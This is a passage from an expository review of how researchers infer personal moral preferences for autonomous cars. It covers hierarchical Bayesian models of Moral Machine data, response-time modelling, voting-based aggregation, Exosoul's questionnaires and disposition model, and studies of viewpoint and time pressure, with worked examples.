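The left side is the posterior, which measures how plausible each combination of weights, norm and covariance is given the answers. The first factor on the right is the likelihood. The logistic formula gives a probability *p* that the respondent would swerve in each scenario, and the likelihood is the product of *p* for every answer where the respondent swerved and 1 − *p* for every answer where the respondent stayed on course. The second factor penalises personal weights that lie far from the norm, more heavily where people in the group have similar weights. The last two factors are starting assumptions that the norm is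 centred on zero for every feature and that strong correlations between weights are somewhat unlikely.

Kim and colleagues illustrated the model with 99 random respondents from Denmark, who had given 1,287 answers. With 18 weights per person, an 18-number norm and 171 distinct entries in the covariance matrix, the model has 1,971 unknown numbers, more than there are answers. The second factor makes it possible to estimate them, and the model produced a Danish norm and visibly different weights for individual Danes.

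### An example with one weight

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a single weight. Suppose every question sets one pedestrian against the car's one passenger, with everything else equal. Let *w* be the value of the pedestrian minus the value of the passenger. The chance of sparing the pedestrian is then σ(*w*), where σ is the logistic function. In this invented example, the group norm is 0.5 with a variance of 1, so about two thirds of the group have a weight between −0.5 and 1.5. Maria answers eight questions and spares the pedestrian in six.

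If the software ignores the group, its best estimate is the weight at which someone spares the pedestrian 75 percent of the time. That weight is ln(6/2) = 1.10. If it uses the group norm, the most probable weight solves

6 − 8σ(*w*) = (*w* − 0.5) / 1

The left side is the number of times Maria spared the pedestrian, minus the number we would expect from someone with weight *w*. The right side is the distance of *w* from the norm, divided by the group's variance. Both sides equal 0.37 when *w* is about 0.87, a weight at which we would expect her to spare the pedestrian 5.63 times. The variance of the estimate is roughly 1 / (1 + 8 × 0.704 × 0.296) = 0.375, down from 1 before she answered anything.

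| Times the person spares the pedestrian | Estimate without the group norm | Estimate with it | Predicted chance of sparing the next pedestrian, with the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers yet | none | 0.50 | 62% |
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.81 | 69% |
| 0 of 1 | minus infinity | 0.00 | 50% |
| 6 of 8 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 70% |
| 8 of 8 | infinite | 1.72 | 85% |
| 60 of 80 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 74% |

The group norm matters most when answers are few, and hardly matters after 80. Without it, someone who spares the pedestrian eight times out of eight would get an infinite weight, and the car would predict that this person always spares the pedestrian. With the norm, the estimate is 1.72. A surprising answer also moves the estimate further than an expected one. Sparing the passenger in the first question lowers it by 0.5, whereas sparing the pedestrian raises it by 0.31.

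The more the group disagrees, the less its norm affects the estimate. If the group's variance were 0.25 instead of 1, Maria's six out of eight would give an estimate of 0.67. If it were 4, the estimate would be 1.01.

Even with the norm, eight answers leave Maria's weight quite uncertain. The standard deviation of her estimate is 0.61, so her true weight could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.3 to 2.1, and there is about an 8 percent chance that she favours passengers. A real session is even less informative, because its 13 questions have to cover nine factors, and most factors get only one or two questions.

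### How one answer informs several weights

The covariance matrix lets each answer inform the estimates of related moral weights. Kim and colleagues give the example of a culture that highly values infants and so probably also highly values pregnant women, since the two ideas are close. If the group's answers show this pattern, the software also uses a person's answers about infants to adjust its estimate of how much that person values pregnant women.

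The size of the shift depends on the correlation. Suppose the group also has a weight for cyclists, with a norm of 0.3 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that the cyclist and pedestrian weights have a correlation of 0.8. Maria's answers raised her pedestrian weight by 0.37, so her estimated cyclist weight rises by 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29, to 0.59, although nobody has asked her about cyclists. The variance of that estimate falls from 1 to 0.6. If the correlation were zero, her estimated cyclist weight would have stayed at 0.3.

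This is how 13 answers can be used to estimate 18 weights, but the inference holds only on average. Someone who is considerate towards pedestrians but furious with cyclists would get a cyclist weight that is too high, and would have no reason to suspect the error unless the car displayed the weight. A sensible questionnaire would use the same mathematics to ask next about whichever weight is still most uncertain, which the Moral Machine didn't do.

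### Eight answers to learn from, five to predict

To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 people who had completed at least one session and kept each person's first 13 answers, 130,000 in all. From these they drew groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 people. The model learned from the first eight answers of everyone in a group and predicted the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models:

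| Model | Weights apply to | Each person has their own weights | Learns from other people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | characters | no | yes |
| Shared feature weights | abstract features | no | yes |
| Separate individuals | abstract features | yes | no |
| Full model | abstract features | yes | yes |

The full model and both shared models became more accurate as the groups grew, but the model of separate individuals did not, because it estimates each person's weights only from that person's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy between the two shared models to abstraction, the difference between shared feature weights and the full model to personal differences, and the difference between separate individuals and the full model to the group norm.

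The most important comparison for a moral profile is with shared feature weights, because it shows whether personal weights improve on a good average. Kim and colleagues report that they do, but their groups were so small that the average was based on at most 1,024 answers. A carmaker would have millions of answers, which would make the average better and harder to improve on.

The groups in this test were also random samples of the website's visitors. So a norm for people in general helps, even without sorting them by country or religion.

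*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) tests the same method on simulated respondents, whose true weights the researchers knew because they had generated them. They based the respondents roughly on the Danish results, gave each one 13 dilemmas, and again used eight answers for learning and five for testing. In one population the weights followed a bell curve. Five others had the same averages and covariances but skewed distributions, as might happen if most people had a mild preference and a few had an extreme one.

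This study's version of Kim and colleagues' model started with the correct norm and covariance matrix. It beat a model that used only a person's own answers in every population, including the skewed ones, so even an imperfect norm helped. But in the skewed populations it lost to a neural network that had learned only from other people's answers and used no information about the person whose choices it was predicting. Training that network further on the person's eight answers made no significant difference.

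That result weakens the case for a short moral questionnaire. On this evidence, a carmaker with a lot of group data might do as well by ignoring the buyer's answers. The answers still have some value, since the model of separate individuals extracted some information from them, and the study suggests combining them with group data. They would also matter more in a population that disagreed more. And a car that predicts an average user very well may still fail unusual users, who are the reason to build personal profiles.

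Inconsistent answers also limit how accurate any method can be. If Maria's true weight is 0.87, she spares the pedestrian 70 percent of the time. Software that knew the weight exactly would predict "pedestrian" every time and be wrong in three cases out of ten. For this reason, the simulation study includes a model with perfect knowledge of each respondent's weights. A low prediction score can therefore mean a bad profile or an inconsistent person. Telling them apart requires asking the same question again on another day, which a single session of 13 questions doesn't do.

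### Response time as evidence

The Moral Machine also recorded how long each answer took. Kim and colleagues examined 22,451 answers from 1,727 respondents in the United States, leaving out those that took more than two minutes because visitors could take breaks. They estimated each person's weights from the answers and used them to predict the chance of swerving in each dilemma. People took longer to answer when that chance was near 50 percent. The model hadn't used any response times, so this is some independent evidence that its weights are related to how people decide.

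It also means a quick answer may reveal a stronger preference than a slow one. Suppose Maria takes 20 seconds to decide to spare the pedestrian, and another user takes three seconds to make the same choice. Their answers alone would give them the same weight, but the second user's is probably higher.

The standard way to make this precise is a drift-diffusion model. It assumes that evidence for the two options builds up in the mind, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two boundaries and triggers a choice. The greater the difference in value between the options, the faster the evidence drifts towards the better one. In its simplest form, this model yields the same logistic curve for choices, and it adds a formula for the average decision time:

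*T*(*d*) = *T*(0) × tanh(*d*/2) / (*d*/2)

Here *d* is the difference in value and *T*(0) is the average response time when the person is indifferent. If *T*(0) is 10 seconds, the person takes 9.4 seconds on average when *d* is 0.87 and 6.0 seconds when *d* is 3. So response times can separate a strong preference from a weak one, but average times for a weak preference are almost the same as for indifference. A single response time gives little information because times vary a lot around the average.

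In their 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues leave learning from response times to future work. Richard Kim's MIT master's thesis from the same year, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, takes it up. It describes three mechanisms that let software infer moral values from few observations: abstraction, the relation between individuals and their society, and response times. It expresses these in two Bayesian models. A companion abstract by Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues, *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, describes a model that combines the weighted features with a drift-diffusion process. They trained it on 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents and report that it predicted both choices and response times. It also separates sources of uncertainty that an ordinary choice model does not distinguish.

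People can also answer slowly for reasons other than a close call. A crash with ten characters takes longer to read than one with two. Andrejević, White and colleagues (2022), in *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision caution*, found that people also slowed down when they judged bad actions and when they expected to learn more about the context. Someone who thinks for a long time before condemning an action may just be careful. If a car timed Maria's answers to a prompt while she was also watching the road, her response times would be weaker evidence than they are on a website. A questionnaire at home could still use response times to decide which answers to ask about again, starting with those that took longest.

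### Fitting individuals and then averaging them

The most ambitious use of the Moral Machine data fits a model to each individual and then discards the differences. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose that a car facing a dilemma should hold a vote among models of real people. Their system works in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons between outcomes from many people. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.
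2. Learn a model of each person's preferences, here a weighted sum of 22 features.
3. Combine all these models into one by averaging the weights.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to work out how everyone would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule.

The car would take the last step only after every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law had not settled the matter.

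With real voters, different voting rules often produce different winners. Plurality picks the option with the most first places, while the Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that for the kind of combined model they use, the option with the highest average value wins under all the common rules. The car can therefore calculate one weighted sum for each option and pick the largest, without simulating an election. They also prove that under two of the common rules, removing a losing option never changes the winner, so the car wouldn't reverse its choice between two manoeuvres because a third had become impossible.

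Step 2 yields more than a million very rough moral profiles. The data contain an average of 14 comparisons per person, fewer than the 22 weights to be learned, and Noothigattu and colleagues suggest collecting a few dozen. The roughness does little harm for their purpose because random errors mostly cancel when the profiles are averaged, but a car that used a single profile would be subject to that profile's full error. This is why Kim and colleagues need a group norm and Noothigattu and colleagues do not. Kim and colleagues' work leaves open how a car should combine different people's preferences, and they see the voting system as a complement to it.

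A moral argument also supports averaging. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a position paper by Conitzer and others, which suggests that a combined system might be morally better than any single human because individual mistakes cancel out. Pulling Maria's weight back toward the norm makes sense if it differs because she misread two questions, but it erases a conviction if she has thought hard about the matter and disagrees with most people. Kim and colleagues' formula moves her weight by the same amount in either case.

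Averaging people's weights gives very consistent people more influence, because the size of a person's weights reflects how reliably they act on them. Suppose two people have a weight of 0.5 for pedestrians over passengers and a third has −2. The average is −0.33, so the car protects the passenger, although two of the three would more often spare the pedestrian.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on an average. It presents language models with 10,000 dilemmas and summarises each model's choices in nine numbers, one for each Moral Machine factor. It then measures how far these are from the same nine numbers for all human respondents combined. A language model could score perfectly on this measure and still predict any particular person's choices poorly.

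### One model for 89 people

*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) is a recent Dutch study that shows how much a single model can miss. The researchers recruited 89 people on a university campus, 78 percent of them students, and kept the data of 87. Each participant answered 24 questions about what an autonomous vehicle should do. The options differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of their life the victim had already lived, the legality of the car's action and environmental harm.

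Gros and colleagues' model first applies a fixed rule that an option with no harm or a minor injury always beats one with a serious injury or a death. If both options fall in the same category, a logistic model decides, using one set of weights for serious harm and another for minor harm. These weights are the same for everyone. Gros and colleagues tested the model in five rounds, each time fitting it to four fifths of the data and predicting the rest. It predicted 63.8 percent of choices on average, ranging from 57.5 to 66.6 percent across rounds, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

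This is well below the 73 to 77 percent that Agrawal and colleagues reached with shared weights on Moral Machine data, but the questions were harder. Both options in every question were on the same side of the line, so the model's score did not include easy predictions, such as that people prefer a bruise to a death.

Disagreement between participants is probably another reason, since no single set of weights can predict both sides of a disagreement. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.29, even in a group of mostly young people from one university. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions about a shared judgement. Gros and colleagues attribute most of the variation to real differences in values, because participants passed attention checks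 and rarely declined to choose. For a larger sample, they suggest a mixed logit model, which lets weights vary from person to person, similar to the approach of Kim and colleagues.

But some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. Personal weights would not remove that part of the disagreement, and the study doesn't show how large it is, so we don't know whether a personal profile would have reached 65 percent or 80.

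### Identical answers in different groups

With a group norm, a person's estimate depends partly on how similar people have answered, and when the person has answered few questions, this can change what the car does. Suppose two people in different groups each spare the pedestrian in three questions out of eight. The first person's group has a norm of 0.5 and a variance of 1, so the estimate is −0.17 and the car favours the passenger. The second person's group has a norm of 1.5 and the same variance, so the estimate is +0.17 and the car favours the pedestrian. If each had spared the pedestrian in 30 questions out of 80, the estimates would be −0.46 and −0.41, and both cars would favour the passenger.

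Kim and colleagues say that a group can be a country, a culture or a region. A manufacturer that grouped its customers by nationality would be stereotyping them, and it might gain little from doing so. The Moral Machine's respondents differed little by age, income or religion, and the tests worked with random groups.

Country norms may also misrepresent why countries differ. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* presents a model of choices and response times in which people in different cultures value outcomes similarly but differ in decision bias, a general leaning towards one response. If that is right, software that compares two countries could record reluctance to act as lower regard for the people whom acting would save. A separate weight for swerving would account for some of this bias.

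It seems safest to use one broad norm with a large variance and ask each person enough questions that the norm soon stops mattering. The car could also follow a standard rule instead of using a weight until the person's own answers had reduced that weight's variance below some limit.

### Features that the list leaves out

The methods in this section can learn weights only for the features they are given. If a feature that affects someone's answers is missing, its influence ends up in the weights of other features. Suppose a respondent thinks a car should never swerve, whoever is in the way, and staying on course kills a pedestrian in seven of eight questions. A model without a weight for swerving would wrongly give pedestrians a low weight for this person. More answers of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty in that estimate without correcting it.

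Combinations of features cause a similar problem. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), which also uses Moral Machine data, identifies an "age of responsibility" as one of three patterns that simpler models had missed. Participants in the Dutch study similarly reported that they often cared less about who was to blame when the victim was a child. A weighted sum with one weight for children and one for blame misses this, because it deducts as much for blame when a six-year-old runs into the road as when an adult does. Agrawal and colleagues addressed the problem by adding features, but in a personal profile each extra feature is another weight to learn from the same few answers.

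Asking people what is missing helps somewhat. When Gros and colleagues asked whether their six attributes completely defined the decision, 19 percent said yes, 48 percent said maybe and 33 percent said no. Suggested additions included social status, which the designers had removed for simplicity, and harm to the car's own occupants, which is what a personal ethics setting is supposed to weigh.

### From hypothetical deaths to ordinary driving

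Kim and colleagues learned weights from Moral Machine dilemmas and tested them on other Moral Machine dilemmas. The next experiment they propose is to learn someone's principles in one setting and apply them in another. For a car, that other setting would be ordinary traffic. The Moral Machine has no feature for lost time, so we can't learn from it how much delay Maria would accept to give a cyclist more room.

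The Dutch results give some reason to doubt that weights would carry over. When serious injury or death was at stake, severe environmental damage counted about a third as much as harming someone with no responsibility for the danger (0.60 against 1.90). When the worst outcome was a minor injury, it counted about 1.4 times as much (1.00 against 0.72). Differences in how consistently people answered the two types of question can't alone explain this change, because they would multiply all the weights by a common factor and leave the ratio the same. The exact ratios are uncertain because many of the estimated weights were strongly correlated. Still, they suggest that people's priorities change with the stakes, and Gros and colleagues conclude that a car needs separate weights for serious and minor harm.

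A profile for everyday driving would then have to be built from answers to everyday questions or from records of driving itself. Either could supply far more than 13 observations, and the same statistics would apply, with a group norm for passing distances instead of one for how people weigh lives. After a few hundred overtaking manoeuvres, the group norm would hardly affect the estimate for an individual driver. The main difficulty would then be choosing features that distinguish selfishness from inattention or a pothole when a driver passes close to a cyclist.

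## Exosoul's profiles from questionnaires about everyday conduct

Researchers at the University of L'Aquila in Italy have tried to build moral profiles from questions about everyday conduct instead of fatal crashes. Their project, Exosoul, aims to give each person a "software exoskeleton", a program that sits between the user and other digital systems and applies the user's ethical and privacy preferences. It deals with soft ethics, so it works only within the law. The published evidence comes from surveys, none of them about driving.

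Exosoul's intended uses include autonomous cars. In such a car, one part makes decisions and actuators, such as the brakes and steering, carry them out. Exosoul proposes placing an "ethical actuator" between the two to intercept commands and block those that the user's preferences rule out. If Maria's car decided to close the gap to the vehicle ahead so that nobody could merge, her ethical actuator would stop the command before it reached the accelerator. Blocking a command could be dangerous if the car had already begun the manoeuvre, so including her preferences in the planning would be safer. Either approach would require the manufacturer's cooperation, and Exosoul expects its users to deal only with systems whose makers cooperate.

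### Virtuous and opportunist students

The project's first attempt at a profile used personality traits. Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022), in *Exosoul*, surveyed 330 young people at the university, with an average age of 20.5, and kept the data of 317 after removing outliers. Participants rated statements such as "I tend to manipulate others to get my way" from 1 to 5. The statements measured seven traits:

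- idealism, the belief that one should never harm others
- relativism, the belief that right and wrong depend on the situation
- honesty-humility, a tendency to deal fairly even when one could exploit people
- conscientiousness
- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends
- narcissism
- normativism, an outlook that derives value from external norms, such as law and order

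Each student's scores define a point in seven-dimensional space. To find groups, Alfieri and colleagues first used a method that starts with every student alone and repeatedly merges the two most compatible groups. The resulting tree suggested two clusters. They then ran k-means, which assigns each student to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. With *k* = 2, this gave 210 "virtuous" students and 107 "opportunists", who differed most in honesty-humility. They also ran it with *k* = 4, because an existing theory combines high or low idealism with high or low relativism into four moral philosophies. This gave 86 "legalist", 79 "sensible", 77 "opportunist" and 75 "virtuous" students.

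The students also reported how often they violated other people's privacy, infringed copyright and took precautions online. The table gives averages in standard deviations from the mean of all students. Its last two columns show how much of the variation between students the clusters account for, calculated from the test statistics that Alfieri and colleagues report.

| Self-reported behaviour | Virtuous (of two clusters) | Opportunist (of two clusters) | Variation explained by two clusters | Variation explained by four clusters |
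|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | −0.20 | 0.39 | 8% | 7% |
| Copyright infringement | −0.21 | 0.41 | 9% | 8% |
| Caution | 0.10 | −0.20 | 2% | 4% |

The differences are statistically significant but of little use for predicting one person's behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random opportunist reports more privacy violations than a random virtuous student about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Four clusters do hardly any better than two. Alfieri and colleagues also report assigning 98.7 percent of students to the correct one of the two clusters, but they used the traits that had defined the clusters, so this figure doesn't show how well the clusters predict behaviour.

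The Exosoul researchers intended a cluster to be only a starting profile for a new user, which the software would refine as the user confirmed its choices. A cluster would then serve much like Kim and colleagues' group norm, but people within each cluster vary so much that a few of the user's own answers should soon outweigh it. The project later abandoned the approach. A year later, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, cited the "poor predictive powers" of the first questionnaire and concluded that labels such as "idealistic" or "Machiavellian" don't determine how people act in specific circumstances.

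### Self-reports and actual cheating

Even the modest link in the first study was between two sets of statements by the same students, because nobody observed what they did online. *The Sociable and the Deviant* (She, Ronay and den Hartog, 2024) used similar traits to sort 400 British adults into five personality profiles and asked them about misconduct at work. Members of the "all-round malevolent" profile admitted to a lot of it. "Social narcissists", who are outgoing and conscientious as well as narcissistic, admitted to less.

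Three months later, 326 of the participants came back to play games for small sums of money. In one game, they rolled a virtual die and reported the result, knowing that nobody could check. Reporting a five earned the most, and reporting a six earned nothing. Honest players would report a five 17 percent of the time. The malevolent group did so 35 percent of the time and the social narcissists 34 percent, while the other three groups did not differ significantly from the honest rate. In a second game, participants could claim to have solved impossible puzzles. The number of false claims varied across the five profiles, but no two profiles differed significantly.

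A carmaker that relied on a questionnaire could therefore mistake social narcissists for considerate people. But the experiment gives equal reason not to judge individuals by their group. The excess of fives would be this large if only about a fifth of the social narcissists reported a five whatever they had rolled. Cheating can be detected only in the group as a whole, since any particular five may be genuine.

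### Thirteen everyday scenarios

The 2023 questionnaire no longer covered personality and instead asked people what they would do in 13 short scenarios, each with a yes-or-no question. In one, the machine that manages the queue at a post office breaks down just as you are about to leave, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. Do you stop and help? In another, a private park has trees with ripe fruit, the gate is open and nobody is around. Do you go in and steal some? Other scenarios involve a lost wallet containing €1,000, a request for donations on Wikipedia, and a roommate who showers every day during water rationing.

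After each choice, the respondent scores four reasons from 1 (very little) to 5 (very much), according to how much each weighed on the decision:

- consequences for others
- consequences for me
- my personal experiences
- respect for the law, which the project later broadened to social norms

This is an improvement on the Moral Machine, where software has to infer people's reasons from their choices. Two people may both refuse the fruit, one out of respect for property and the other out of fear of getting caught. They would probably behave differently on an empty road with no cameras.

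Alfieri and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 122 people, of whom 88 finished it, in an average of 26 minutes. They had designed some scenarios to bring out one reason in particular, and checked whether respondents scored that reason highly. The results were mixed. The 76 respondents who refused to take the fruit gave respect for the law a high average score of 4.04, as intended, but they scored personal experience almost as highly, at 4.01. Personal experience scored above 4 in nearly every example that Alfieri and colleagues show, and they concede that it is not very informative. They planned to replace it with two narrower reasons, the satisfaction a choice brings and the self-image it creates.

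Some of the yes-or-no answers also reveal little about individuals. When asked whether they would secretly raise their own exam grades online, 83 of the 88 participants said no. If Maria says no, her answer barely distinguishes her from other users, and she may be giving it only because it is the acceptable one. The pilot did not test whether the answers predict how people behave.

### From an answer to a disposition

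To apply an answer about fruit to some other situation, software needs a description of both in common terms. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, provide one. They treat a moral preference as a disposition, much like the tendency of glass to break when somebody drops it. Their model has three parts:

- A world setting is a list of facts that are true or false. For the fruit, these include "private property", "no one observing" and "presence of desirable object".
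- An action denotation describes what an action means morally in that setting, by scoring it from 1 to 5 on the four reasons.
- A disposition links a setting and the available denotations to the one that the person chooses.

The designers of the questionnaire write the settings and the denotations, and respondents need never see them. Donati and colleagues work through the case of a user who takes the fruit:

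| Reason | Designers' scores for taking the fruit | Designers' scores for leaving it | User's reasons for taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for others | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Consequences for me | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Social norms | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Personal experience | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The software first checks that the user's reasons fit the action. It adds up the smaller number in each row and divides the result by the sum of the larger ones:

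similarity = (1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9 / 12 = 0.75

The designers choose a threshold, here 0.7. Because 0.75 is above it, the software accepts the answer and stores this person's disposition to choose (1, 4, 1, 3) over (5, 2, 5, 4) in the fruit setting. The stored choice consists of scores and doesn't mention fruit, so the software can look for similar options in other settings.

If the similarity is too low, the software ignores the answer. This filter removes careless answers, but it also removes sensible ones whose reasons differ from the designers'. Suppose someone leaves the fruit mainly for fear of getting caught and scores the reasons (2, 5, 3, 4). The similarity to the designers' scores for leaving it is 11/19, or 0.58, so the software discards the answer. Fear of this kind may be common. In the 2023 pilot, people who refused the fruit gave consequences for themselves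 an average score of 3.76, far above the 2 in the designers' example. Designers can lower the threshold until every answer counts, but the filter then no longer removes careless answers.

Taking the fruit is also an odd example of soft ethics, since it may well be theft. Donati and colleagues both reply that many communities accept the practice and expect autonomous systems to have built-in legal limits that no preference can override.

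### Letting a car merge

The purpose of the model is to handle situations that the questionnaire never mentioned. When a new setting and its options match a stored disposition exactly, the software repeats the stored choice. Otherwise, Donati and colleagues leave the method to the system's designers or users. The software could do nothing or choose at random, or it could follow rules such as these:

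1. If the user once chose among some of the options now on offer, repeat that choice.
2. If the user once chose among a larger set of options, repeat that choice if it is still available.
3. If several past choices qualify, follow the one from the closest setting, counting how many facts differ, or the one with the most similar options.

Their example is a digital assistant that can swap its place in an electronic queue with a person in a wheelchair. The user has never faced this choice, but the assistant makes the swap based on the user's disposition in a similar setting with similar options.

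Suppose Maria has answered two questions. She would let a shopper with one item go ahead of her at a supermarket, but if she were late for a train, she would not give up her place at the ticket machine to a stranger who was also late. Her car is driving her to a meeting when another car needs to merge from a lane that is about to end. Assume that the designers give each choice, "let them in" or "keep my place", the same score in all three settings.

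| Fact | Supermarket | Ticket machine | Merging car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to go ahead of me | yes | yes | yes |
| I have priority | yes | yes | yes |
| People are waiting behind me | yes | yes | yes |
| I am in a hurry | no | yes | yes |
| The other person caused the problem | no | yes | ? |
| **Maria's choice** | lets them in | keeps her place | |

If the merging driver did not cause the problem, the new setting differs from each of the old ones by one fact, and the rules don't cover it. If the driver did cause it, the setting matches the ticket machine exactly, and Maria's car keeps its place. The outcome depends on how the software classifies a driver who stays in the closing lane until the end. Some people see this as pushing in and others as the correct way to merge. The designers have to choose between these views before the software can apply Maria's ethics to the merge.

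Adding a sixth fact, "we are moving at speed", would not change the order of the two distances. It would be true only of the merge, so it would add one to both. Yet to most people, speed is the most important difference between a road and a supermarket. The scores have a similar weakness. Donati and colleagues suggest a 5 for the effect on others of helping the post-office clerk. That is the top of the scale, so preventing a collision could not score higher.

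The rules also limit what the car can do for Maria. Rule 1 only repeats a choice from an earlier set of options. It couldn't select a move to an empty lane on the other side, even if that would let the merging driver in without disadvantaging Maria, because she had no similar option at the supermarket or the ticket machine. Donati and colleagues warn that an extra option can change people's choices, as when someone prefers an apple to a peach only if there is also a pear. Even when the rules give an answer, "let them in" doesn't specify how hard to brake or how large a gap to leave. It could at most select a setting in an ordinary motion planner, such as the altruistic one that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated.

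### Consistency and similarity

All of this assumes that people act consistently in similar settings. Donati and colleagues admit that they may not, but when a helpful person acts selfishly, they presume that something has interfered, as when a stressful job makes a kind person cold. That is a fair description of kindness, but it makes the assumption very hard to refute, because any exception can count as interference. In a car, interference may be normal. If Maria is considerate except when she is late, and she is late most mornings, a profile that records only that she is considerate will be wrong on most of her commutes.

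The designers can add the interfering factor to the list of facts, as the example above does with "I am in a hurry". But each new fact doubles the number of possible settings, so five facts give 32 and ten give 1,024. The questionnaire covers at most 13. A longer list makes each disposition more accurate, but it applies in fewer situations. Donati and colleagues see the same trade-off in the list of reasons, where more detail makes it harder to generalise.

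The model also turns a single answer into a rule. If Maria would let another car in seven times out of ten, there is a 30 percent chance that her one answer produces the wrong rule, and the software can't record that she was close to undecided. Kim and colleagues' method would change her weight only a little after one answer. Donati and colleagues say that dispositions come in degrees, since some people are more courageous than others, but their formal mapping leaves this out. They suggest probabilistic rules for future work, which would bring their approach closer to Kim and colleagues'.

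The project has changed how it decides which scenarios are similar. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the model, which grouped scenarios by which of the four reasons the designer meant to stress, giving 16 possible categories. A preference found in one scenario then applied to its whole category. Someone who took the fruit and gave the law a low score was classed as "law defying" in every scenario about the law, from tax returns to speed limits. The 2026 model is more careful because it compares settings fact by fact, but designers still choose the facts, score the actions and set the threshold. Donati and colleagues treat the scores as objective for simplicity, but allow that each user could have their own.

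The car could explain its decisions more easily this way than with a list of weights. It could tell Maria that it kept its place because of her answer about the ticket machine, and she could object that the two cases have nothing in common. Her objection would correct both the similarity measure and her profile.

### Profiles from a role-playing game

A questionnaire also assumes that people know their values and can put numbers on them. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) doubt this in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, and instead had ten people play a role-playing game about digital privacy. The participants played as themselves, in two groups, for one and a half to two hours. In one of the eight main scenarios, a concierge asks for help setting up an email account, and the players don't know that he has information they need. The participants kept diaries of their decisions and regrets, and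 afterwards compared the game with their own lives.

GPT-4o, a language model, then wrote a moral profile of each player in prose. A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions about new privacy scenarios, and De Ninno and colleagues compared their answers with the model's predictions from the profiles. They report that the predictions were better when they were based on a person's motives and knowledge of the subject as well as their actions.

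The game records people arguing and changing their minds, which a score from 1 to 5 cannot. But ten players with ten questions each yield only 100 predictions. If 75 were right, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 66 and 84 percent. The players also decided in front of a group, whereas Maria usually drives alone. De Ninno and colleagues told the language model not to treat choices in the game as signs of a stable moral identity. That caution is sensible, but it makes the game an awkward basis for a profile that a car would use for years. The final test compared predictions with what the players said they would do, so it does not measure the gap between what people say and what they do.

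*Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) acknowledges that designers can't capture people's ethics completely in advance, because accurate profiling is hard, and calls for continuous elicitation. Reichert and colleagues' service-robot framework allows for this. Users can state their profile when they register, start from a default that adapts over time, or let the robot learn from their feedback.

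### What a driving test would need

Nobody in this line of work has yet compared a profile with how its owner drives. In a fairly simple first test, drivers would answer the questionnaire and later encounter merging cars in a simulator, sometimes while in a hurry and sometimes not, without knowing which of their decisions were being tested. The software would predict each decision from their dispositions.

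A moral profile has to predict better than a guess that everyone will give the most common answer. In the 2023 pilot, software that predicted "no" for everyone would have been right 86 percent of the time about the fruit and 94 percent of the time about the exam grades. The profile should also predict better than a record of what the same driver did at the last few merges. If that record is more accurate than the 13 questionnaire answers, the questionnaire would be useful mainly in the first weeks of ownership, before the car has data on its owner's driving.

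## How viewpoint and time pressure change a moral judgement, and how much weight the moment deserves

Maria might fill in a moral questionnaire at home, with time to think and nothing at stake. In her car, she is a passenger and may have only seconds to decide. Psychologists have varied viewpoint and time pressure in crash dilemmas and found that each can change what people choose. Their participants looked at drawings or drove a virtual car, and none sat in a real autonomous vehicle.

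### Viewpoint and a five-second limit

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that used drawings adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first, a car was about to hit a pedestrian and could avoid this only by swerving, which would kill its one passenger. 807 US residents imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Some had five seconds to choose, so that they would answer intuitively, and others had thirty, so that they could deliberate.

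People given five seconds to decide sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5 percent of the time, and people given thirty seconds did so 36.5 percent of the time. Viewpoint made a smaller difference. People who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian in 32.4 percent of cases, so even they usually let the passenger die. The figure was 30.7 percent for observers and 22.8 percent for people who imagined being the pedestrian.

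The next five studies each changed a detail of the drawing, and the last one combined most of these changes. The table gives odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of sacrificing the pedestrian divided by the chance of not doing so. A ratio of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Study | Participants (number analysed) | What was new | Odds of sacrificing the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 807 (609) | One passenger against one pedestrian | × 0.44 under time pressure; × 1.64 for the passenger's viewpoint compared with the pedestrian's |
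| 2 | 848 (603) | The car would kill the passenger unless it swerved | × 0.87, not significant |
| 3 | 393 (286) | A second passenger | × 1.93 |
| 4 | 428 (308) | The second passenger is a child | × 1.06, not significant |
| 5 | 302 (all) | The passenger sits in the back, not in the "driver's" seat | × 2.23 |
| 6 | 608 (all) | The pedestrian crosses on red | × 0.61, probably because people misread the traffic light |
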